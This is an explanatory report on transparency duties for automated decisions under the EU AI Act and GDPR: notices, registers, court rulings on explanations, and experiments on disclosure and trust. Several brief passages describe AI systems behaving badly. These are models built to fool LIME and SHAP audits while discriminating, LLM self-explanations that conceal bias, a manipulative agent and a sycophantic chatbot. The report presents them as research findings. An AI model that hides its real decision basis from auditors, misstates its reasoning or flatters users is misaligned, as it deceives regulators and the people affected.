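From December 2027 the AI Act adds two notices for high-risk systems. One, in Article 26(7), requires an employer to inform the affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. Rating the performance of call centre staff with software is a high-risk use, for example, so the operator would have to tell the staff and their representatives first. The article doesn't give workers a veto or specify how much the employer must disclose, though national employment law may go further.

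Under Article 26(11) of the AI Act, a deployer must inform people if it uses an Annex III system to make, or help make, decisions about them. This goes further than the GDPR's item on automated decisions because it applies even when an employee has the final say. Suppose the operator's CV tool ranks a candidate for a shop job 150th out of 200. The operator must tell her that it uses the tool, even if a manager reads every CV. New York City already requires notice for some hiring tools.

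Recital 93 of the Act adds that the notice should describe the system's purpose and the type of decision, and mention the right to an explanation. The good notice above would already cover most of this. The article itself sets no format or deadline, so an operator could put one sentence in the middle of its privacy policy and argue that it had complied.

### Public registers

A register lets anyone look up a system, even if they never received a notice. The European Union's *Article 49* requires the provider of a stand-alone high-risk system to enter it in an EU database before selling it. The entry gives the provider's contact details, the system's purpose, a short description of its inputs and logic, the countries where it is available and the instructions for use. Public bodies that use high-risk systems must register too, but private companies that use them generally don't have to. The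 refused applicant could look up Norvane's system only if she knew the supplier's name, which the weak notice doesn't give her. Even then, the database wouldn't show that the phone operator uses the system.

Under the European Union's *Article 49, EU AI Act* (2024), providers register police, migration and border control systems in a non-public section of the EU database. Only the Commission and certain national authorities can see it, and even this section omits the description of the systems' inputs and logic.

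In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping registration for Annex III systems that their providers consider not to be high-risk, but the 2026 amendment kept the duty and only shortened the form. Keeping it was the right choice, because a provider that wrongly exempts itself avoids almost all the other high-risk duties, and the entry may be the only public sign that it has done so. Registration, like the other high-risk duties, becomes compulsory in practice only in December 2027, so the number of entries is not yet evidence of how complete the database is.

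The UK and the Netherlands already have registers of the algorithms their governments use. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a two-tier template, with a plain-language summary for the public and a more detailed part for experts, according to the Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*. Computer Weekly's *Latest list of AI in government decision-making published* reports that the records cover the data, the technology, how risks are managed and the role of staff.

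The UK had 125 records in April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, a post on the OECD's AI website. The government had promised to publish a record for every relevant tool that its departments had identified by March 2025, and did so by the end of that year. But the departments decided which tools to identify, and the promise did not cover their associated public bodies, such as agencies. Without a total for tools in use, nobody can calculate what share of them have a record.

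The Dutch register is much larger. On 5 June 2026, the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 513 participating organisations and 1,450 descriptions, up from 1,034 the previous July. Each entry gives an algorithm's purpose, legal basis, data sources and risks, according to Waag's *Algoritmeregister van de Nederlandse Overheid*. One entry describes a decision tree that helps the health inspectorate choose which new care providers to look at first.

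Coverage varies widely between cities. Amsterdam has about five times as many inhabitants as Breda, but it had 69 entries and Breda had 2. Maastricht and Dordrecht had joined but had published nothing, and Gouda hadn't joined. These gaps probably reflect how much effort each city put into registration more than how many algorithms it uses.

Estimates of what is missing from the register vary too. *Overheid nog steeds niet transparant over algoritmes* (December 2024), by the campaign group Open State Foundation, put the register's coverage at only 2% after two years. That figure rests on an estimated total, because nobody has counted the actual one. The register has roughly doubled in size since then, so on the same basis it would now cover about 4%.

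Some public bodies have counted their own algorithms, which gives a firmer comparison. In June 2025 the finance ministry (Ministerie van Financiën) reported that the tax authority had 84 algorithms with an impact on people. It had dealt with 39 of them in 35 published entries, grouping some together. A month later the justice ministry (Ministerie van JenV, 2025) reported 14 published entries and 18 still to come across justice and asylum. Only three of the ten high-risk systems among them were in the register.

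Even these totals depend on public bodies classifying their systems honestly. The Dutch national audit office, the Algemene Rekenkamer, found in 2024 that public bodies had rated 30 of their AI systems as high-risk. It warned that they had an incentive to give systems a lower risk rating to avoid the AI Act's strict requirements.

Dutch public bodies have no general legal duty to use the register. The interior ministry (Ministerie van BZK) said in its *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025) that it didn't consider such a duty appropriate for now, but had asked government auditors to check the quality and completeness of the entries.

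There is little evidence on who consults the register. A 2023 study for the Algoritmeregister, based on interviews with 50 people, identified nine groups of possible users, including citizens, journalists, supervisors and businesses. The ministry's letter describes citizens as the main intended audience but notes that the register increasingly serves public bodies, supervisors and researchers, though this is an official's impression rather than a count of visitors. Waag recommends that people who help clients with digital services look up the algorithm that affected a client. That seems more realistic than expecting people to browse 1,450 entries themselves, and it would make a register worthwhile even with few visitors.

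### Whether people receive notices and read them

In March 2026, 25 European data protection authorities started checking how well organisations meet the GDPR's information duties, according to the EDPB's *CEF 2026* (2026). The law firm CMS says the authorities analyse the results of such actions the following year, so the findings are due in 2027.

Fines are a poor substitute for these findings because they show which cases authorities pursued, not how many notices are bad. Fines for insufficient information had reached €252 million by February 2025, and it was the fifth most common type of GDPR violation, according to figures in Privacy Laws & Business' *EDPB to probe into GDPR transparency and information obligations*.

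The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues, 2025), a study of how Dutch public bodies use software to select files for closer checks. It draws on 36 complete replies to a questionnaire sent to 86 public service bodies, whether or not they used such software, and on group interviews with 11 bodies. All but one of those interviewed were struggling with whether, and how fully, to tell people about the selection. Their decisions didn't mention the selection. Some thought that few citizens benefited from the algorithm register, but they had not necessarily put the information in their privacy notices or on their websites instead.

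The public bodies said little because they did not want to increase distrust of government, and some feared that people who knew the selection criteria would evade checks. Many also believed that selection does not affect the outcome, because an employee examines each file afterwards. One organisation used an algorithm to choose whom to invite for extra help, but did not mention this in the invitation because it wanted the conversation to be about the help.

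That last reason is fair when the result is an offer of help, but the others are weaker when selection leads to a check. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 households, 5% of which have made a mistake in a benefit claim, and the software selects 40% of households in the first district and 10% in the second, regardless of who made a mistake. Employees who treat every file identically will find about 20 mistakes in the first district and 5 in the second, so the selection affects who faces consequences. A body can also tell someone that software selected her file without revealing the criteria.

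The researchers call their findings indicative because few organisations replied. The government agreed in the Ministerie van BZK's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026) that the findings can't be generalised, but it is considering them as part of a possible change to administrative law.

Two other studies reached similar conclusions. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2025) examined the ten largest Dutch municipalities and found that their information about algorithms fell short. When it requested their impact assessments under freedom of information law, eight of the ten missed the legal deadline. In Australia, government bodies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025. Researchers at the University of Sydney found that many of these were hard to find or uninformative, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements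 hard to find, new report finds* (2026).

People often don't read the notices they receive. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to join an invented social network. About 74% chose a quick sign-up that skipped the privacy policy. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on it, although reading it should have taken about half an hour. Almost all participants missed a clause in the terms of service that demanded their first-born child as payment. The experiment predates current AI services, and its participants had little at stake. People who need a phone contract might read more carefully, but they might also be in more of a hurry.

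The operator can cheaply test how its own applicants respond to the two notices. It could randomly assign 500 applicants to see the weak notice and 500 to see the good one, then ask them a week later who decided on their application and what they could do about a refusal. It could also count how many in each group asked Norvane for their files before applying.

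## Explaining a decision to the person affected

If the operator used the good notice, the refused applicant knows that a computer made the decision and that Norvane supplied the score, but she doesn't yet know why the operator refused her. The GDPR entitles her to an explanation if she asks for one, and the AI Act gives a similar right to some other people.

### The rights in the two laws

Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, a person can ask a controller whether it makes automated decisions about her. If it does, it must give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The privacy notice must contain this too, but by the time she asks, there is a particular decision to explain. The controller must normally reply within a month, free of charge.

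Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits automated decisions unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or she has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let her ask for human intervention, express her view and contest the decision.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers some decisions that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions don't.

| | GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 |
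|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Those made without meaningful human involvement | Those based on the output of an Annex III high-risk system, even if a person decides; critical infrastructure is excluded |
| Effect on the person | Legal or similarly significant | The same, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Who explains | The controller | The deployer |
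| What it explains | The logic, significance and consequences | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Starting date | May 2018 | December 2027, with the exemption for older systems |

Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the right to an explanation. The phone applicant would use the GDPR, because nobody at the operator looked at her application. The job candidate whom the CV tool ranked 150th out of 200 would need Article 86, because a manager read every CV.

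The courts have decided that the GDPR gives people a right to have an individual decision explained. Lawyers had disagreed about this for years, and Sandra Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that no such right existed. Only recital 71 uses the word "explanation", and recitals aren't binding.

### When a score is itself a decision

A lender refused a German woman, known as OQ, a loan after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the decisions.

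In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held in *OQ v Land Hessen* that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If calculating a score were only preparation for the lender's decision, OQ could not have obtained an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would have had no duty to give one and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

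The phone operator refuses everyone below its threshold, so it draws strongly on Norvane's score. The applicant can therefore ask both the operator and Norvane for an explanation, and Norvane needs its own exception under Article 22. Norvane can explain only why she scored 412, because the operator set the threshold of 430. If the operator's contract required Norvane to supply its part of the explanation, she would not need to write a second letter.

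The judgment doesn't define "strongly". A lender whose staff weigh the score against an applicant's income and overturn a third of the results would probably fall outside the ruling. Companies therefore have a reason to add a human reviewer, and courts have to examine what that reviewer does.

### Uber, Ola and the symbolic reviewer

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined this in April 2023, in three linked rulings on the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one case, Uber had deactivated four drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Its messages gave three of them no details of what they had supposedly done, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. Uber argued that employees had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court considered the reviews little more than "a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court, the barristers' chambers of Jacob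 Turner, who advised the drivers' lawyer.

The court reached this conclusion for three of the four drivers because nobody had heard their side and Uber hadn't shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome (Turki, 2026, *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*). An employee who confirms 300 refusals in 20 minutes would be unlikely to pass this test.

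In the other two cases, drivers wanted to know how the apps allocated work, set prices and rated them. The court found that Uber's pricing system "taken as a whole, affects the drivers to a considerable extent" (quoted in the AI Incident Database), because it applies to every trip, even though a single fare matters little. Ola had to explain its earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores". According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the Ola ruling, the court required the information to be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision or to challenge it.

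The companies replied that disclosure would expose trade secrets and help fraudsters evade detection. The court found it disproportionate to withhold the information from people who had lost work. It ordered Uber to disclose the factors behind the deactivations and their weight "at an aggregate level", according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, a statement by the drivers' union ADCU.

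The drivers won but did not immediately get their explanations. In October 2023 a court found that Uber still hadn't complied in two drivers' cases. The penalties had reached €584,000 and were growing by €4,000 a day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million for unlawful automated decisions and insufficient information about profiling. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reported that the authority had investigated Uber's conduct from 2018 to 2022 after complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber is appealing. According to a news report on Euronext, it argues that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that permanent deactivations were never automatic, and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost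 their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one of the five years and excludes drivers suspended for suspected fraud, so it greatly understates how many drivers the case concerns.

### What an explanation must contain

The most detailed guidance comes from a case in which an Austrian mobile operator refused a woman, known as CK, a contract for €10 a month. An automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had rated her credit as insufficient. When she asked for an explanation, D&B sent her information showing that her credit was very good, and said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

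An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this didn't explain the score. D&B sent nothing further, and the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that D&B had done enough. CK went back to court. The judges appointed an expert, who listed what D&B should disclose at a minimum:

- the personal data it had used;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value it gave her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

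The expert also wanted D&B to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the calculation.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU confirmed that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" but didn't adopt the expert's list. It held that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A generality such as "equal weighting" gives too little detail. The company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how they led to the result. The company must do this even if its model is complicated.

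The judges derived this standard from the purpose of the right, which is to let people give their view of a decision and contest it. CK couldn't dispute "equal weighting" because it contains no claim about her that could be wrong.

The word "actually" means that the operator has to write the explanation from the log entry for that application. If Norvane has released version 4.3 since the refusal, a description of that version doesn't explain a score from version 4.2. In CK's case, D&B had apparently sent her one result and the phone company another. If the Austrian court confirms this, D&B must give her the real credit profile and explain the difference.

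The Austrian judges had worried that a company could invent an explanation, and the CJEU only partly addressed this. A person can see her data and check that they are correct, but the ruling doesn't guarantee her the means to check the calculation. Only someone who can rerun the model, such as a regulator, could do that.

The CJEU ruled that if a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. A national law can't decide the outcome in advance, as Austria's did by excluding access as a rule where a trade secret was at stake.

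*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) welcomes this as a first step but notes that consumers still can't demand the weights directly. The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) sees an incentive for companies to prepare a simple explanation, because doing so may spare them from revealing technical details. The procedure is also far too slow for someone who needs a phone, as more than five years passed between the 2019 ruling and the CJEU's judgment.

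### A scorecard explained in three ways

The CJEU suggested one form of explanation that a national court could accept: telling the person how far a change in her data would have changed the result. A small scorecard makes it easy to compare this with other forms. Suppose a different phone company scores an applicant like this:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Base | 500 |
| Payment history | +80 |
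| Short address history | −30 |
| Two defaults, at −30 each | −60 |
| **Total** | **490** |

The company requires 520 points, so it refuses him. It could explain this in three ways:

| Form | What the company writes | What he learns |
|---|---|---|
| List of factors | "We considered your payment history, your time at your address and any defaults." | Which records to check, but not which ones counted against him |
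| Weighted factors | The table above, and the threshold of 520 | The defaults cost him most, and he was 30 points short |
| Changed result | "With one default instead of two, you would have scored 520 and we would have accepted you." | One wrong entry would be enough to reverse the refusal |

If one of the defaults belongs to someone with the same name, the third form shows him at once that the error is worth correcting. With only the list, he might waste his month proving how long he has lived at his address.

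The third form, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation, can also leave out something important. A longer address history would also have brought him to 520, by removing the 30-point deduction. The company chooses which change to mention, and it might choose one he can do nothing about. It should mention the changes he could make or dispute and include the points, all of which fit in a short letter.

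The points reveal much more of the company's method than a counterfactual does. If each of the three factors has five possible values, a competitor could reconstruct the whole scorecard from five well-chosen letters, because each letter shows the points for one value of every factor. A company with a real secret therefore has a reason to prefer giving a counterfactual, and an authority that has to balance the interests could accept that as a compromise.

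### Why complex models are harder to explain

In the scorecard, each item has a fixed number of points. In a complex model, the effect of one item can depend on the others. Suppose Norvane's model deducts 60 points if an applicant has both a default and a short address history, and nothing if she has only one of them. The refused applicant has both. Three reasonable methods of dividing up the 60 points give three different answers:

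| Method | Default | Short address history |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one item from her application and see what changes | −60 | −60 |
| Add one item to an application with neither | 0 | 0 |
| Average the effect over both orders of adding them | −30 | −30 |

The arithmetic is correct in all three rows. The last row uses the principle behind SHAP, a popular explanation method. An operator that wanted to play down the role of the address could choose whichever method made the address look least important.

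In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods and found that they often disagreed about which inputs mattered most. The data scientists they interviewed had no principled way to choose between the methods and often relied on habit or personal preference.

An explanation can also be wrong about the cause of a decision. LIME, another common method, makes many slightly altered copies of an application, scores them all and fits a simple model to the results. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that recognised these copies. The models discriminated against real people but scored the copies by a harmless rule, so the explanations often gave that rule as the reason. One model discriminated by gender on German credit data. Slack's team designed the models to deceive, so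 the experiment doesn't show how often honest companies produce false explanations, but it does show that a regulator can't clear a model of discrimination based on these explanations alone.

Language models can describe their decisions in fluent sentences, which makes errors harder to notice. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton et al., 2025) measured what influenced a model's answer by changing one detail of the question at a time, then compared the results with the model's own explanation. Some explanations concealed the influence of social bias. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne et al., 2025) asked models for counterfactuals, meaning changes to an input that would have altered their answer. The models usually proposed far larger changes than necessary. When asked for the smallest possible change, they tended to propose one too small to alter the answer. Newer models may do better,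 but an operator should test a counterfactual before sending it to an applicant.

A counterfactual explanation is easy to test on a credit model. Norvane can load the archived version 4.2, remove one default from the applicant's 40 inputs and run it again. If the score rises from 412 to 436, the statement "with one default fewer, we would have accepted you" is true of that model, however complex it is. Norvane has to change related inputs together, because removing a default may also alter the number of late payments. It must also choose among many possible changes, but each result is a fact about the model rather than an approximation.

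*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2019) argues that companies should use models that people can read directly instead of trying to explain opaque ones. It disputes the common belief that readable models must be less accurate, particularly for well-organised data such as credit records. A supplier that insists on a complex model should be able to show how much accuracy the complexity adds. If the gain is half a percentage point, a readable scorecard would probably serve applicants better.

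### Whether explanations help people find mistakes

Experiments on explanations have had mixed results, and most have tested people who use an AI system's advice, such as the operator's reviewers, rather than people affected by a decision, such as the applicant.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 3,800 participants to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Participants who could see the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its estimates. But they were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

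In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), Jakob Schoeffer, Maria De-Arteaga and Niklas Kühl had people match short biographies to occupations. An AI system recommended an answer and highlighted the words it was based on. The highlighting didn't help participants tell right recommendations from wrong ones. They overrode stereotyped recommendations more often when the highlighted words were obviously about gender, but tended to accept recommendations, including stereotyped errors, when the words seemed relevant to the job.

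Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations do help in some conditions. In five studies, 731 participants solved mazes with a simulated AI assistant. They were less likely to accept its wrong answers when the explanation made checking an answer much easier than solving the maze themselves.

That result is encouraging for the refused applicant, because she can check some claims better than anyone at the operator can. If the letter mentions an unpaid bill from March 2026, she can look at her bank statement, but if it attributes 12 points to "regional factors", she has nothing to check. The operator should therefore name the specific records behind the score, even if they account for only part of it.

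Credit reports provide some direct evidence that people can find errors in their own data. In a study that the US Federal Trade Commission reported to Congress in 2012, 1,001 consumers reviewed their credit reports with a researcher's help. About 26% found at least one potentially important error, and 13% had their score change after they disputed the report. The participants saw their files rather than an explanation of a refusal, and they had expert help that few applicants have. But if even a small fraction of the operator's refusals rest on similar errors, a letter that directs people to the right entry could help them get some of those refusals reversed.

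### How access requests fare in practice

The applicant first needs a proper reply from the organisation. In 2024, 32 European data protection authorities asked 1,185 organisations how they handled the right of access, and two thirds of the authorities rated compliance between average and high.

Researchers who send real requests tend to get worse results. For *How Do App Vendors Respond to Subject Access Requests?* (2020), Jacob Leon Kröger, Jens Lindemann and Dominik Herrmann sent access requests to the makers of 225 mobile apps in three rounds between 2015 and 2019. The companies fulfilled 15% to 53% of the requests, depending on the round, and about a fifth to a quarter of the companies couldn't be reached or never replied. Compliance fell between the GDPR's start in May 2018 and the final round.

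Requests for an explanation are harder to answer than requests for a copy of the data. For *Explaining Automated Decision-Making* (2022), Jacob Dexe and colleagues recruited customers of 26 insurers in five European countries to ask how the companies had set their premiums. The replies had many gaps. The paper suggests that differences between the GDPR's translations may be partly responsible, since the Dutch word for "meaningful" is closer to "useful". In the D&B case, the CJEU held that the different meanings complement each other, so an insurer can no longer choose the least demanding one. The requests all predate that judgment, and companies may answer better now.

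People learn more when they compare replies. René Mahieu, Hadi Asghari and Michel van Eeten (2018) worked with Dutch volunteers who sent more than 100 requests. Individually, the volunteers found the answers of little use, but comparing different organisations' answers to similar requests showed which were poor. The same approach could expose a false explanation of a credit score. One applicant can't tell whether a claim of "equal weighting" is true, but 50 applicants comparing results might find that two of them had almost the same data and very different scores. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Worker data rights under the GDPR and beyond* recommends strengthening collective enforcement so that representatives can more easily act on workers' behalf.

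The staff time an operator needs to explain its decisions depends mostly on its records. Suppose it refuses 4,000 applicants a month and 2% of them ask for an explanation. That makes 80 letters a month. If software fills in the data, score, threshold and a tested counterfactual from the log, and an employee spends 15 minutes checking each letter, the work takes 20 hours a month. Without usable logs, each letter could require a separate investigation at two companies.

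### The proposed amendments, tested on old cases

The GDPR amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 would let organisations refuse more access requests. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a company could refuse a request, or charge a fee, if someone abused the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. Another amendment would make automated decisions easier to justify. At present, if a human could have made the decision equally well, that can count against a company's claim that automation was necessary for a contract. Under the proposal, it would no longer be enough to defeat the claim.

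In a 2026 study for the European Trade Union Institute, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec examined how the amendments might have changed four workplace cases that had ended in enforcement or a successful claim, including cases against Uber and Ola. According to Turki, they concluded that the drivers would have found it harder to obtain their data, because the companies could have argued that the drivers really wanted evidence for an employment dispute. Uber could also have argued more easily that its contracts with drivers made automated fraud detection necessary.

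The study identifies a real weakness in the proposal, but it can't measure the overall effect. The researchers chose cases that workers had won, so the amendments could only make the outcomes worse for them. A sample that included groundless requests might have shown some benefits. An institute with ties to trade unions produced the results, which are predictions of what judges would have done. The results also concern the Commission's text, which the member states have since revised and the Parliament is still debating.

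Supporters of the amendments can point to abuse. In one German case that reached the CJEU, a man signed up for an optician's newsletter, asked for access to his data 13 days later and demanded at least €1,000 in compensation when the optician refused. The optician accused him of doing this systematically. Honest requests can be expensive too. If a dismissed manager asks for every email that mentions her, someone may have to read thousands of messages and remove other people's data. But the €5 billion savings estimate covers the whole package, so it doesn't measure what access requests cost.

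The GDPR already lets companies refuse requests that are "manifestly unfounded or excessive". A test based on the person's purpose would go much further, because people often want their data for a dispute. In 2023 the CJEU held that a patient could get a free first copy of his dental records without giving a reason, even though he wanted them for a possible claim against the dentist. Commenting on the proposal, the EU's data protection authorities welcomed a clearer definition of abuse but wanted it to depend on abusive intent. A test of intent is better because it could stop someone who manufactures compensation claims without stopping the Uber drivers.

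The refused phone applicant would be safer under either version than a driver who wants two years of trip records to prove that Uber underpaid him. According to the D&B judgment, the main purpose of the right to an explanation is to let people contest automated decisions, so if she requests an explanation for that purpose, she is exercising her data protection rights. The change to the necessity test wouldn't remove the operator's duty to explain its decision or to let her ask for a human review.

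## Testing whether disclosure earns trust

EU lawmakers expect disclosure to build trust as well as to help people contest decisions. Researchers have tested this in many experiments, but their results are hard to compare because "trust" can mean three things:

- Stated trust is an attitude that people report in a survey, such as a rating of 5 out of 7 for the phone operator's honesty.
- Reliance is behaviour, such as following an AI system's advice.
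- Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is. People who have it follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice, which Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, call appropriate reliance.

Raising trust is clearly worthwhile only if that trust is calibrated to the system's reliability. Suppose an employee reviews 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations from a model and follows 80% of them, whether they are right or wrong. A friendlier screen then raises this to 90%. Her correct decisions rise from 740 to 820 if the model is right 900 times, but fall from 380 to 340 if it is right only 300 times. Her stated trust could rise by the same amount in both cases.

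A disclosure has worked if it lowers trust in a bad system. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that showed some participants the tactics of a manipulative AI agent they were dealing with. These participants rated the agent's good intentions at 3.51, against 5.02 in the other group, and changed their beliefs less. The gap in ratings was 0.84 standard deviations, which is large for this kind of research. One drawback was that both groups ended up trusting AI in general less.

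### Who discloses

The best-known experiments concern people who admit to using AI in their work. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann report 13 experiments in which participants consistently placed less trust in people and organisations that disclosed using AI. According to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), more than 5,000 people took part. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when adverts disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

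Disclosing AI use still lowered trust when the wording was softer, such as a statement that a person had reviewed the AI's work, and when disclosure was compulsory. But trust fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use, so a company that is likely to be found out has a reason to disclose first. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long found a similar pattern in public health messages, where disclosure at the start preserved the institution's credibility and a later revelation damaged it.

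Schilke and Reimann think people see AI use as departing from how work should be done. For *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), they asked 94 people to imagine working at a warehouse whose managing director had sent a colleague a dismissal letter. Participants who learned that he had drafted it with ChatGPT rated their trust in him at 2.38, compared with 2.81 among the others (d = 0.46). With about 47 people in each group, an experiment can reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.58 or larger, so the size of this one is uncertain, although a further experiment showed the same pattern. Schilke and Reimann expect this loss of trust to shrink as AI use becomes routine.

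Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins also found a penalty in a study of 547 people, which they preregistered by publishing their plan beforehand. The penalty applied both to messages AI had written and to messages it had only helped to write. *The authenticity penalty* describes 16 preregistered experiments on creative writing with 27,491 participants, in which disclosure lowered ratings by an average of 6.2% (d = 0.24).

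These experiments mostly measure how much people say they trust someone they expected to do the work personally. They can't show whether the loss of trust was deserved, because a letter drafted with ChatGPT may be better or worse than one written without it. The phone operator probably faces a smaller risk than these results suggest, since few applicants think an employee works out credit scores by hand.

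Some results suggest otherwise. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), 415 participants' trust averaged 3.69 for comments labelled as human, 2.88 for those labelled as AI-written and 2.71 for those without a label. The difference between the last two isn't significant. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers of research abstracts speculated about who had written an abstract if it had no label. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) reports that disclosure ended the speculation and made the abstracts seem more trustworthy. Disclosure may therefore do little to reduce trust where people already suspect AI.

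### What is at stake

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades. On average, consumers responded slightly less favourably to AI (d = −0.21), but the effect was smaller in more realistic studies and almost absent in the most recent years. A penalty found in an imagined scenario is therefore weak evidence of how people spend their own money.

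A field experiment on an Asian car-buying platform provides better evidence. In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues randomly assigned 152,634 shoppers to seven versions of the product pages, for cars costing about $62,000 on average. Some shoppers saw a review summary listing strengths and weaknesses, and others saw such a summary labelled "AI-Generated". Each of these groups had about 22,000 shoppers. The label raised the rate of dealer appointments from 2.51% to 2.97%, but purchases fell from 70 to 38.

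The researchers suggest that shoppers believed the AI had processed a large number of reviews, so they took both the strengths and the weaknesses more seriously. If so, the label reduced sales because it increased trust in the summary. Some shoppers may have avoided an expensive mistake, so "backfires" describes the result for the platform better than the result for shoppers. When the summary listed only strengths, purchases barely differed, at 87 with the label and 85 without. Taken alone, the drop from 70 to 38 purchases is unlikely to be due to chance, but the researchers made several comparisons and the numbers are small.

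MediaCat's trade report *AI disclosure* describes research in which disclosing the use of AI cut advert click-through rates by 2.23 percentage points. The effect was stronger for handmade products and weaker when the advert emphasised the efficiency of machines. This fits Schilke and Reimann's explanation, because AI is more out of place in handmade work than in work where efficiency matters most. A credit applicant has more at stake than someone looking at an advert, but usually has less freedom to walk away than a car buyer.

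### Whether people can check

A label that gives people nothing to check may change their opinion of a chatbot without changing what they do. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner saying that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. Warnings that it might agree with users even when they were wrong slightly lowered stated trust (d between −0.11 and −0.18). But people who saw the warnings were about as convinced they were in the right as those who saw no label, and no more willing to repair the relationship. The title of *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) gives a similar result for messages about public policy.

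A label can move trust in the wrong direction. In an experiment reported in The Debrief's *AI-generated content*, 433 people rated eight social media posts about topics such as food safety. An AI label made true posts less credible and false posts more credible. Averaging the results for true and false posts could have hidden both effects.

Explanations usually increase stated trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, found a moderate positive correlation across 90 studies. Researchers have to include wrong answers to test whether explanations also make people better at spotting mistakes. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered hard factual questions with help from an AI system that was wrong half the time. The researchers did not tell them how often the system was wrong or whether their own answers were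 right.

| What came with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Participants' answers correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations raised participants' agreement with both right and wrong answers. Links to sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, as a disclosure should. However, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, which isn't always the case outside an experiment.

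Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, also found more reliance and no gain in accuracy among 320 people who predicted strangers' incomes or exam results with an AI's help. Explanations had a more favourable effect in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where they raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. The rate at which people overrode wrong advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, which could be due to chance. Explanations may therefore help when a system is usually right, even if they don't help people recognise its mistakes. Among the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, interventions such as explanations improved appropriate reliance in seven, worsened it in five and had no explicit effect in six.

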